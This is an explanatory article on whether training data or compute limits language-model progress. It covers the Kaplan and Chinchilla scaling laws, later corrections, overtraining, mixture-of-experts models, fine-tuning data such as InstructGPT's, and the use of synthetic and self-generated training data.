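# Data and compute as bottlenecks to AI progress, and whether models can generate their own training data

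## What a language model is trained on, and what counts as a bottleneck

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. By picking one, adding it to the passage and predicting again, it can write an essay, a computer program or a proof. The quality of its predictions depends on the size of the model, the text it learns from, and the computing power, or compute, used to train it. Developers can buy more chips and build bigger models, but people have written a limited amount of text, and only a small part of it is expert work. Researchers disagree about which of these inputs now limits progress, and about whether models can write useful training data for themselves.

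### Tokens, parameters and loss

Before a model can use a text, software splits it into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens to turn 16.2 billion words into 22.9 billion tokens. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gives 0.8 English words per token as a rule of thumb. Developers count training text in tokens, and D stands for the number of tokens a model trains on.

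Each token enters the model as a list of numbers. The model multiplies that list by a series of large grids of numbers, and the last result gives the probabilities for the next token. Training adjusts the numbers in the grids, which are called parameters. Their count, N, is the model's size.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text outside its training data. For each token, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, one half gives 0.69 and one tenth gives 2.3. The model's loss, L, is the average over all the tokens. A model that gave equal probability to each of 50,257 possible tokens would have a loss of 10.8. Some researchers call the loss log-perplexity, because perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2.3 is a perplexity of about 10, which is equivalent to choosing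 at random among ten tokens.

### What each stage of training consumes

Pretraining comes first and takes longest. The model learns to predict the next token across a very large collection of web pages, books, articles and code, and by doing so picks up grammar, facts and some ability to reason. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct next token is already in the text.

Fine-tuning continues training with a much smaller set of chosen examples, typically questions with good answers. The arithmetic stays the same, except that training now lowers the loss on the answer's tokens. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) puts the usual number of examples at thousands to millions.

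In reinforcement learning, the developer supplies questions without answers. The model writes its own attempts, a verifier scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) writes a fine-tuning data set as pairs (x, y) of a question and its response, and a reinforcement-learning data set as the questions x alone. The verifier can be a unit test that runs the model's code, a program that checks proofs, or another model, such as one trained on people's rankings of answers. A set of tasks together with its scoring method is called an environment.

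The quantities differ enormously from stage to stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the full training record of a 32-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory.

| Stage | What it consumes | Amount for Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (main run) | running text | 5.5 trillion tokens |
| Fine-tuning on answers | questions with written answers | about 2.25 million examples |
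| Fine-tuning on preferences | questions, each with a better and a worse answer | 200,000 pairs |
| Reinforcement learning | questions and a verifier | about 100,000 questions |

Pretraining, including two short extensions, one on selected documents and one on long ones, took about 47 of the project's 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 chips. The later stages took about nine days, partly because the team ran each of them several times to find good settings. At $2 per chip-hour, the project cost $2.75 million.

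### What training costs

A simple rule connects size, text and compute. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation, and a training run costs about

C ≈ 6ND.

*All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, written at Google DeepMind, derives the 6 from matrix multiplication. Suppose T tokens pass through a matrix with P rows and M columns, which has P × M parameters. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, for a total of 2TPM operations. This is the count for the forward pass, which produces the predictions.

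Training then needs a backward pass, which calculates how a small change in each parameter would change the loss. For each matrix, this takes two more matrix products, each as large as the one in the forward pass. One calculates how the matrix's parameters affect the loss, which training uses to adjust them. The other calculates how the matrix's inputs affect the loss, which is used in the same calculation for the preceding matrix. Together they take 4TPM operations. Including the forward pass, the total is 6 operations per parameter per token, or 6ND over all matrices and training tokens.

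Companies may use this rule to estimate their training compute under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which accompany the EU's AI Act. The European Commission works through the case of a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

Doubling either the parameters or the tokens would double the bill.

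The rule has two common exceptions. The first is long passages, because the rule leaves out the work of comparing each token with the others in the same passage. For a model that represents each token by about 8,000 numbers, that work equals the rest only when passages reach some 64,000 tokens. The second is mixture-of-experts models, which include many recent models and send each token through only some of their parameters. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model with 550 billion parameters, of which 55 billion are active for any one token. With 20 trillion training tokens, the active count gives about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the full count would overstate the compute tenfold.

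Generating text needs no backward pass, so it takes about 2N operations per token, a third of what training takes. This ratio matters whenever a model writes training data. The compute needed for generation is also why many developers overtrain, which means training a smaller model on more tokens than would give the lowest loss for the training budget. The smaller model then takes less compute to run for users.

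### When an input is a bottleneck

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts the loss from the inputs. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and described their losses with the form

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since no predictor can know which of several sensible words a writer will choose. A/N^a is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. Researchers estimate the positive constants A, B, a and b from experiments. Doubling N divides the parameter term by 2^a, and doubling D divides the data term by 2^b.

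In a hypothetical model, the parameter term is 0.05, the data term is 0.40, and doubling either input cuts its term by a fifth. Doubling the parameters then lowers the loss by 0.01, while doubling the tokens lowers it by 0.08 for the same additional compute. Even infinitely many parameters would lower the loss by only 0.05, because it cannot fall below E + B/D^b with the same text. Kaplan and colleagues had already found in 2020 that returns diminished whenever they held either N or D fixed and increased the other.

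A 1% increase in the number of parameters, N, lowers the loss by about 1% of a·A/N^a, and a 1% increase in the number of training tokens, D, lowers it by about 1% of b·B/D^b. If text is free and the compute budget is fixed, the loss is lowest when these two gains are equal, and that split between parameters and tokens is called compute-optimal.

Text often costs money, so the bottleneck is the input that would lower the loss most per dollar spent on it. A large data term does not by itself make data the bottleneck. A developer with a large data term may have plenty of unused text but too little compute to train on it, in which case its bottleneck is compute. Data is the bottleneck when the developer has already trained on all the useful text it has. More compute can then do little except enlarge the model or repeat the same text, and a dollar spent on collecting, commissioning or generating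 new data would lower the loss much more.

In 2024, Epoch AI used the formula from Hoffmann and colleagues to estimate how much a model would improve if it kept growing while its training text stayed fixed. The improvement levelled off at roughly what a hundredfold increase in compute would bring if the model and the text grew together. Epoch AI also observed that the leading laboratories were then spending far more on compute than on data, and expected this to reverse if data became the bottleneck. Spending is therefore a useful sign of which input is the bottleneck, although a company may buy little data because nobody sells the kind it wants.

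### Too little, too poor, or not there at all

The formula treats all tokens alike, but developers' complaints about data are usually more specific. Tom Davidson distinguishes three kinds of data shortage in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay on whether a lack of data would stop AI from speeding up its own development. Davidson credits the breakdown to Herbie Bradley.

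A shortage of quantity means that a developer needs more of the kind of data it already has, such as more articles like those in Wikipedia. A shortage of quality means that the data cover the right skill but demonstrate it poorly. For example, a developer may have plenty of solved mathematics problems but want experts' step-by-step solutions to hard ones. A shortage of coverage means that the data lack some knowledge or skill. For example, a collection of finished spreadsheets, however large, does not show how an analyst builds a financial model in Excel.

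Only quantity appears directly in the formula, as D. Better quality would change the constants, since each token would lower the loss more. A gap in coverage may not show up at all, because developers usually measure loss on text similar to the training text, so a skill missing from the training text is likely to be missing from the test text too.

An experiment by NVIDIA shows that coverage can matter a lot even when quantity hardly changes. The company trained a smaller model, which had already seen 14.9 trillion tokens, on another 100 billion, under 1% more. Including legal documents and questions in that last portion raised average accuracy on LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks, from 64.6% to 74.7%. Part of the gain probably comes from practice for the test, since several of the added data sets contain the kinds of questions found in LegalBench. Even so, another 100 billion tokens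 of ordinary web text would probably not have raised accuracy this much.

### Copying a stronger model, or learning from one's own attempts

Another model had written or reworked much of that legal material. Training data written by a model is called synthetic data, and its effects on competition depend on which model wrote it.

In distillation, a developer trains a model on the output of another, usually stronger, model. Ettinger and colleagues did this at the fine-tuning stage, gathering questions from public collections and having QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, two Chinese models already trained to reason at length, write many of the answers. The Allen Institute thus benefited from training that other companies had paid for. Distillation helps followers catch up cheaply, but it offers little to the owner of the strongest model, and it requires access to the stronger model's output.

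Self-generated data comes from the model being trained, or from another model no stronger than it. The clearest example is the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning. Since no stronger model supplies the ability, the improvement has to come from selection. The model tries many times, and a verifier picks out the attempts that worked. A frontier developer can do this as well as anyone, if it can pay for the attempts.

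The European Commission treats synthetic data and distillation differently when it counts compute. A company that generates private synthetic data for a model that may pose systemic risk must count the compute used to generate all of it, including discarded samples. In distillation, the company need not count the compute that trained the parent model. In the Commission's example of synthetic data, a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10. If the same model generates the samples and is trained on them, and each sample is L tokens long, then by the rules above generation takes 100 × 2N × L operations and training takes 10 × 6N × L. Generating the data therefore takes more than three times as much compute as training on it.

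*Olmo 3* reports the results of two ways to continue training a model already fine-tuned on other models' answers. More fine-tuning of this kind, on answers by Qwen3 32B, made the model worse, but reinforcement learning on its own attempts still helped. The score on a 2025 mathematics competition rose from 70.7% to 72.5%, and then to 78.1% after another 21 days on 224 chips. The extra days reused the same questions, so the only new training material was the model's new attempts at them. The score on a test of general chat fell by five points over the same period, which suggests that the gains did not extend to every kind of request.

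The line between distillation and a model generating its own training data is not always sharp. NVIDIA trained more than ten specialised versions of its own model, then used them as teachers for the final one. This is technically distillation, but NVIDIA paid to train the teachers, so a poorer competitor could not have saved money by the same method.

Distillation requires a stronger model that someone else has already trained. Self-generated data requires chips, questions and a way to tell good answers from bad ones, and a rich developer can buy the chips. Can a developer with plenty of compute but little human data generate the training data it lacks?

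## 2020–2022: from larger models to more training text

In 2020 a shortage of training text looked like a distant problem. The best measurements at the time implied that a developer with more compute should put most of it into a bigger model, which would need only a little more text. Experiments at DeepMind overturned that advice in 2022, implying that the amount of text should grow as fast as the model. This raised the question of where developers would find so much text.

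### Why the early measurements favoured bigger models

At OpenAI, Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on 22 million to 23 billion tokens, taken from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. In a choice that later proved important, they left the embedding table, which turns each token into its first list of numbers, out of the parameter count because the results fell on cleaner curves without it.

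"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) found that a language model's loss follows a power law. Each doubling of an input, such as parameters or training tokens, divides the loss by the same factor, as long as no other input is limiting the model. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, and doubling the tokens lowers it by about 6%.

On those figures text looks like the better purchase, a puzzle that the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out. But the 6% applies to a large model that trains on a limited collection until it stops improving. A developer with plenty of text and a fixed compute budget has a different choice to make, between a larger model and a longer run. For that case Kaplan and colleagues fitted another formula:

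L = (N₀/N)^0.077 + (S₀/S)^0.76.

S is the number of training steps, each of which adjusts the parameters once after the model processes a batch of text. N₀ and S₀ are constants. Doubling the steps removes about 41% of the second term, while doubling the parameters removes only about 5% of the first. A fairly short run therefore makes the second term small, leaving mostly the parameter term, which only a bigger model can reduce. Training a very large model and stopping long before it has finished improving gives the lowest loss for a fixed budget.

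"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) suggested that "big models may be more important than big data." In its measurements, the best parameter count, N, grew with compute, C, as C^0.73, and the best number of training tokens, D, grew as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer should use about five times the parameters and twice the tokens. With a thousand times the compute, the model should be 155 times larger but would need only 6.5 times the text. Most of the extra text could go into larger batches, which more chips can process side by side, so training would hardly take longer.

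Kaplan and colleagues also saw that the trend could not continue forever, because with so little extra text, the predicted loss would eventually fall below what their own law for limited data allowed. They estimated that this would happen at about a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and 9 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and described that point as many orders of magnitude away. Less than two years later, DeepMind trained its Gopher model with about 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

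The law influenced the size of OpenAI's GPT-3 and of several later models, according to *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024). Developers kept making models larger while training them on roughly the same amount of text.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
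| Gopher (DeepMind, 2021) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| MT-NLG (Microsoft and NVIDIA, 2022) | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind, 2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

### Three ways of finding the best split

The last row of the table describes the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test a different rule. They too asked how to divide a fixed compute budget between parameters and tokens, but most of their models had more than 500 million parameters, while many of Kaplan's had fewer than 100 million. They estimated the best split in three ways.

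"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" first trained models of fixed sizes, from 70 million to 10 billion parameters, for four different lengths each. The runs were then compared to find which reached the lowest loss for any amount of compute. The best number of parameters (N) and the best number of training tokens (D) both grew as C^0.50, where C is compute.

Next they fixed the compute at nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. For each budget, they trained models of many sizes, giving each as many tokens as the budget allowed. The small models had too few parameters and the large ones saw too little text, so the plot of loss against size was U-shaped, with the best size for that budget at its lowest point. Across the nine budgets, the best number of parameters, N, grew with compute, C, as C^0.49, and the number of training tokens, D, grew as C^0.51.

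Finally they fitted the formula L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b to the losses of all the runs. They obtained

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

This gave exponents of 0.46 for N and 0.54 for D, which would make text slightly more important than the other two methods did.

The split follows from the formula with some calculus. Since C = 6ND, the number of tokens is D = C/(6N), and the loss for a given budget depends on N alone:

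L = E + A/N^a + B × (6N/C)^b.

Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives the compute-optimal balance, in which a 1% increase in either input would lower the loss equally:

a·A/N^a = b·B/D^b.

Replacing D with C/(6N) again and solving for N gives

N = G × (C/6)^(b/(a+b)) and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(a/(a+b)),

where G = (aA/bB)^(1/(a+b)). The constants A and B affect only G, which sets the ratio of tokens to parameters at a given budget. The exponents a and b determine how fast each input should grow. If they are equal, parameters and tokens both grow as the square root of compute, and their ratio never changes.

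The first two methods came very close to that case, with about 20 tokens per parameter. A model with 1 billion parameters should train on 20.2 billion tokens by the first method, and one with a trillion parameters on 21.2 trillion. Substituting D = 20N into C = 6ND gives C = 120N², so N is the square root of C/120. A budget of 10²⁴ FLOP corresponds to about 91 billion parameters and 1.8 trillion tokens. Increasing the budget a thousandfold, to 10²⁷ FLOP, raises both about 32-fold, to 2.9 trillion parameters and 58 trillion tokens. With Kaplan's exponents, the same increase in budget would raise the number of tokens only 6.5-fold.

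### Chinchilla against Gopher

The three methods gave a best model size of 40 to 70 billion parameters for the compute used to train Gopher. DeepMind chose the top of that range and used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, which had a quarter of Gopher's parameters, on more than four times as much text.

Chinchilla answered 67.6% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Gopher scored 60.0% and GPT-3 43.9%. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a collection of varied reasoning and language problems, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%, with Gopher ahead on only four tasks. On reading comprehension questions from high-school exams, Chinchilla scored 82.3% and Gopher 71.6%. Chinchilla also needed only about a quarter of the compute to process each token, because it had a quarter as many parameters.

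Besides splitting compute differently between model size and training text, Chinchilla's training used a newer optimiser, the procedure that decides how far to adjust each parameter, and kept a more precise copy of the parameters. In a separate test with a 680-million-parameter model, these two changes alone lowered the loss, so they probably account for some of Chinchilla's lead. Training on more text also makes it more likely that test passages appear in the training data, so Hoffmann and colleagues gave less weight to tests of text prediction than to MMLU and BIG-bench.

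A smaller experiment better isolates the effect of how compute is split between model size and training text. For a budget of 10²¹ FLOP, Kaplan's rule gave 4.7 billion parameters and Hoffmann's first method gave 2.9 billion. Hoffmann's team trained a model close to each size, with the same shape and settings, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss.

### "Chinchilla's wild implications"

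In July 2022 the blogger nostalgebraist published *Chinchilla's wild implications* on the forum LessWrong. The post uses DeepMind's fitted formula to compare how much a model's limited parameters and limited training text each add to its loss. For Gopher, limited parameters add 0.052 and limited text adds 0.251. For Chinchilla, the figures are 0.083 and 0.163.

Even an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would have a loss of 1.69 + 0.251 = 1.941, slightly above Chinchilla's predicted loss of about 1.937. By this calculation, no developer could have beaten Chinchilla with that amount of text, however much compute it used. nostalgebraist concluded that data, not size, now limited language models, and that most of the famous models of the time were wastefully big.

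nostalgebraist then asked how much text was left, and found the published papers too vague to tell. Specialised material such as computer code looked especially scarce compared with what models could use. Other researchers soon began to estimate the total stock.

The numbers in this argument came from the least reliable of DeepMind's three methods. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI (2024) re-examined that method's fitted formula. They reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a published chart, reading each model's size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the dot's colour. The formula fitted these runs badly. It also implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the other two methods implied about 20, the ratio DeepMind used to train Chinchilla.

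DeepMind's researchers confirmed that the poor fit came from their program, which had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. The resulting numbers were so small that the program stopped before finding the best fit. The same mistake produced margins of error so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. Rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the printed paper added further error, raising the data term by about 13% for a model trained on 100 billion tokens.

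The corrected formula is

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366.

The equations for N and D now give about 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens for Chinchilla's compute budget, nearly matching the model DeepMind built.

The correction weakens nostalgebraist's argument. Gopher's parameter term becomes 0.050 and its data term 0.132, so lack of text was still the larger problem, but by a factor of less than three instead of nearly five. An infinitely large model trained on 300 billion tokens would beat Chinchilla, with a loss of 1.949 against 1.974. With the same text, a model with about 2.2 trillion parameters would match Chinchilla, but training it would take nearly seven times Chinchilla's compute. These differences in loss are small and the constants are uncertain, so the exact figures are not very reliable.

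DeepMind also had text to spare in 2022. Chinchilla's training went through the main collection of web pages 1.24 times and Wikipedia 3.4 times, but used only 13% of the available code and 21% of the news. DeepMind had divided Gopher's compute poorly between model size and training text, and could fix this with text it already had.

### Why Kaplan's answer was different

The two teams disagreed about how fast models should grow as compute increases, and the reasons matter to anyone who uses small experiments to plan large ones. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Developers usually lower it during a run. Kaplan's team used one long schedule for all its runs, so the learning rate had barely fallen in runs stopped early, and their loss was higher than a shorter schedule would have produced.

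Two papers from 2024 tested that explanation and found that it accounts for little of the gap. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, pointed instead to the omission of embeddings from the parameter count. Embeddings are a negligible share of a large model's parameters, but they make up half the total in a model with about 10 million other parameters. Their share shrinks as the model grows, so a count that leaves them out grows proportionally faster than the model's true size. The best model size then appears to grow faster with compute than it does.

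Pearce and Song simulated Kaplan's experiment with the Chinchilla formula, using Kaplan's range of model sizes and excluding embedding parameters. The optimal model size N grew with compute C as C^0.74 to C^0.78, close to Kaplan's exponent of 0.73. They also trained five tiny models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent for these models was 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they excluded the embeddings.

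Porian and colleagues rebuilt Kaplan's experiment and corrected it one step at a time, using more than 900 training runs. Before any corrections, they got an exponent of 0.84 on a large collection of web text. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the compute used by the last layer, which converts the model's final list of numbers into probabilities, and so understated the compute by about 10% for the larger models and about 90% for the smallest. Including it lowered the exponent to 0.71.

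The next problem was the warm-up at the start of a run, when the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan used a warm-up of 1.57 billion tokens for every model, which was longer than the smallest models' entire runs should have been. Those models needed extra text to finish the warm-up, so the best amount of text seemed to rise only slowly with compute. Matching the warm-up to the size of the model brought the exponent to 0.60. Lowering the learning rate properly, as Hoffmann and colleagues had suggested, brought it only to 0.57.

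Batch size explained most of the remaining discrepancy. Kaplan's usual batch held 524,288 tokens, so a small model trained on a small budget had its weights updated only a few hundred times. When Porian and colleagues tuned the batch size and learning rate for each model size, the exponent fell to 0.50, even without lowering the learning rate during training.

The papers differ on how much of the gap comes from counting, partly because they start from different exponents. Kaplan and colleagues measured a raw exponent of 0.88, then corrected it for batch size to get 0.73. Pearce and Song explain the corrected figure, while Porian and colleagues start near the raw one. Both papers attribute the mistake to effects that are large in small models and nearly vanish in big ones, and both support Hoffmann's answer.

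*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) varied the original analysis and also confirmed its guidance. The form of the equation is less certain. *Skaling* (2026) drops the assumption that parameters and text contribute separately to the loss, and combines Chinchilla's exponents with the way Kaplan's formula links the two. On one large set of training runs, the new form cut the prediction error by about two thirds for models larger than those used in the fit. It was barely better than the old form when both the model size and the amount of text were far outside the fitted range, which is the case that matters most to a developer planning a record-size training run.

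The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter also doesn't hold for all text. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by the Chinese company DeepSeek, which found that the best ratio is lower for better data. A developer with excellent text should therefore put more of its compute into parameters.

### Why developers now go far beyond 20 to 1

The Chinchilla rule minimises the loss for a given training budget, but a developer also pays to run the model afterwards. Meta trained Llama 3-70B, released in 2024, on 15 trillion tokens, or 214 for each of its 70 billion parameters. Training took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. By the corrected formula, a model with 175 billion parameters trained on 3.5 trillion tokens would have reached the same loss with about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

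Meta thus used 1.7 times the necessary training compute, and over four times the text, to get a model that takes 60% less compute to run. The smaller model saves about 2.1 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so the savings offset the extra training compute after about 12.5 trillion tokens. A hundred million people using a thousand tokens each per day would use that many in about four months.

Allowing repeated attempts at a problem strengthens the case for small models. Running a 7-billion-parameter model ten times takes the same compute as running a 70-billion-parameter model once. If the small model solves a problem one time in five, ten independent attempts will include a correct answer 89% of the time. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, added this effect to the Chinchilla formula and fitted the result to 106 models. For a fixed amount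 of compute spent running the model, the best choice on their eight tasks was much smaller, and trained on far more text, than Chinchilla's rule recommends.

Roberts and colleagues then trained such models, which outperformed models with the Chinchilla ratio when given the same compute to run. The advantage remained after fine-tuning, although heavily overtrained models were harder to fine-tune. But all the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the tasks were simple. The calculation also counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, which helps in practice only when a verifier can pick out the correct attempt.

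How far a developer overtrains a model depends on what the model is for. Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*, a table of published models, lists 2 trillion training tokens for both the 70-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. That is 29 tokens per parameter for the larger version and 286 for the smaller one, which Meta made to be cheap to run.

| Model | Type | Tokens per parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
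|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta, 2024) | dense | 39 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (Alibaba, 2024) | dense | 554 | 554 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek, 2024) | mixture-of-experts | 22 | 400 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot, 2025) | mixture-of-experts | 15.5 | 484 |

### What mixture-of-experts models change

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, while DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion. Its ratio of training tokens to parameters is almost the same as Chinchilla's if the count includes every parameter, and twenty times higher if it includes only the active ones.

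Compute in a mixture-of-experts model depends on the number of active parameters, but 20 tokens per active parameter is no longer the right target. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that as the number of experts (alternative blocks of parameters) rises, using fewer active parameters and more tokens gives the lowest loss for a fixed compute budget. The added experts increase the model's capacity without adding much compute per token, so the developer can use more of the budget to train on additional text.

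Later experiments favour making an ever smaller share of the model active. A team from the Chinese company Tencent and the University of Macau ran 446 experiments for *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) and found that the best active share falls as the model grows. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) reports that smaller active shares lowered the achievable loss at all five compute budgets tested. The best models had more total parameters but fewer active ones.

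This complicates the common use of tokens per active parameter as a measure of overtraining. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that this ratio has risen 3.1-fold a year since 2022 in models with downloadable weights, and that by August 2025 recent models had about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. Part of that rise is overtraining to save running costs, but part reflects the switch to mixture-of-experts models, for which a higher ratio is best even when running costs do not matter.

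The rate at which training text must grow with compute may not have changed. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), a theoretical analysis, derives the same exponents as for dense models if N counts only active parameters. Extra experts mainly change the constants. If that is right, a thousand times the compute still calls for roughly 32 times the text, but the starting amount is larger. Training DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With the same compute, a dense model following the 20-to-1 rule would have used 3.3 trillion tokens.

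## 2021–2024: how fine-tuning examples and parameter count limit performance

Fine-tuning examples are scarcer than the running text that the Chinchilla rule covers, because somebody usually has to write or check each one. From 2021 to 2024, several teams measured whether a fine-tuned model gains more from extra examples or from extra parameters. Their results seem to conflict. Meta built a good assistant with 1,000 examples, while Google found that translation models kept improving with millions.

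### Pretraining as a substitute for fine-tuning data

At OpenAI, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured how much fine-tuning data pretraining replaces. They trained some models only on Python code, and others on ordinary text first and then on Python. For each pretrained model, they worked out how much additional Python a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss without pretraining. They called this amount the effective data transferred, T, and fitted the formula

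T = 19,000 × F^0.18 × N^0.38.

F is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, in characters, and N is the number of parameters, not counting embeddings. For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives

19,000 × 300,000^0.18 × 40,000,000^0.38 ≈ 142 million characters.

According to the formula, pretraining on text was equivalent to about 475 times as much Python as the model saw in fine-tuning. The measured curves give a figure closer to 1,000 for this case, so the formula is only a rough guide to any single model.

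The exponents matter more than the exact multiple. Increasing the parameters tenfold multiplies T by 2.4, and increasing the fine-tuning data a hundredfold multiplies it by 2.3. A developer with little Python code could therefore get about the same benefit from using a model ten times larger as from collecting a hundred times more code. With a fixed amount of code, models trained only on Python eventually stopped improving as they grew, while pretrained models kept improving.

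The content of the pretraining data also matters. When half of it was code in other programming languages, the same 40-million-parameter model gained the equivalent of about 545 million characters, nearly four times as much as from pretraining on text alone.

The formula holds only when fine-tuning data is scarce, which Hernandez and colleagues defined as at most a tenth of what the model needs to get close to its best loss. When Python data was plentiful, small pretrained models did worse than models trained on Python from the start. The researchers tested only one programming language and measured only how well models predicted the next token of code, so results might differ for fine-tuning on questions and answers.

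### Methods and facts

In *A Few More Examples May Be Worth Billions of Parameters*, published later in 2021, Kirstain, Lewis and colleagues compared adding fine-tuning examples with adding parameters on 12 language tasks. They fine-tuned four sizes of Google's T5 model, from 77 million to 3 billion parameters, on 32 to 2,048 examples.

On most tasks, adding fine-tuning examples and adding parameters both improved performance. The 800-million-parameter model roughly matched the 3-billion-parameter one when given four times as many examples. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, the 800-million-parameter model scored 82.5% with 512 examples. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and at most 64 examples in its prompt, scored 77.5%. Annotators of a similar reading test wrote about 480 questions in a working day, so one person could write enough examples to make up for this difference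 in parameters in little more than a day.

On trivia questions, by contrast, only more parameters helped. The 800-million-parameter model answered 12.0% correctly with 32 fine-tuning examples and 10.7% with 2,048, while GPT-3 answered 71.2%.

To check that the kind of question was responsible, Kirstain and colleagues put the same questions into different formats. Increasing the number of fine-tuning examples from 32 to 2,048 raised the smallest model's score from 14.5 to 52.5 when it could choose from a list of answers, but only from 1.0 to 4.0 when it had to recall the answer. Their explanation is that a model can reuse a method, such as eliminating unlikely options, on new questions, whereas learning one fact, such as the capital of Micronesia, does not help it recall another, such as the capital of Nauru.

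### InstructGPT: a small model that people preferred to GPT-3

The trivia result suggests that fine-tuning is a poor way to teach facts. OpenAI's customers had a different problem with GPT-3, which could continue a text but often ignored what they asked for. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to supply the data for InstructGPT, a version that followed instructions.

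The contractors wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations. For about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked four to nine model-written answers. Ranking four answers yields six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine yields 36, so they produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. OpenAI trained a separate model with 6 billion parameters to predict these preferences, and used it as the verifier for reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts.

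Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When the models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. The final stage of training the largest InstructGPT took about 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 2% of the roughly 3.1 × 10²³ used to pretrain GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that such training was a better investment than larger models, at least for their customers' tasks.

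The choice of examples mattered more than their number. OpenAI also fine-tuned two versions of GPT-3 on about a million examples each, one from Flan, a Google collection of public language tasks, and the other from a similar collection called T0. Both did slightly worse than the model trained on 13,000 demonstrations alone, and contractors preferred InstructGPT to them nearly four times out of five. Public collections were weighted toward tasks that a computer can score, such as classification and short factual questions. Such tasks made up about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%.

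The small model may still have known less than GPT-3. People preferred answers that suited the request better, and GPT-3 often failed to attempt the request at all. On a test of truthfulness, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did slightly worse than an ordinary GPT-3 model of the same size.

### More kinds of task, and room to learn them

By late 2022 Google had expanded Flan to 1,836 tasks, and Chung and colleagues had used it to fine-tune models with up to 540 billion parameters. In *The Flan Collection* (2023), Longpre, Hou and colleagues then tested which features of the collection helped. In one experiment they fine-tuned five sizes of T5 on random selections of tasks, from eight tasks up to the whole collection.

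Each doubling of the number of training tasks added roughly the same number of points on MMLU, the set of exam questions on which Chinchilla had beaten Gopher. The training tasks included no MMLU questions. Only the smallest model scored highest with less than the full collection of tasks, and the larger ones might have improved with thousands more.

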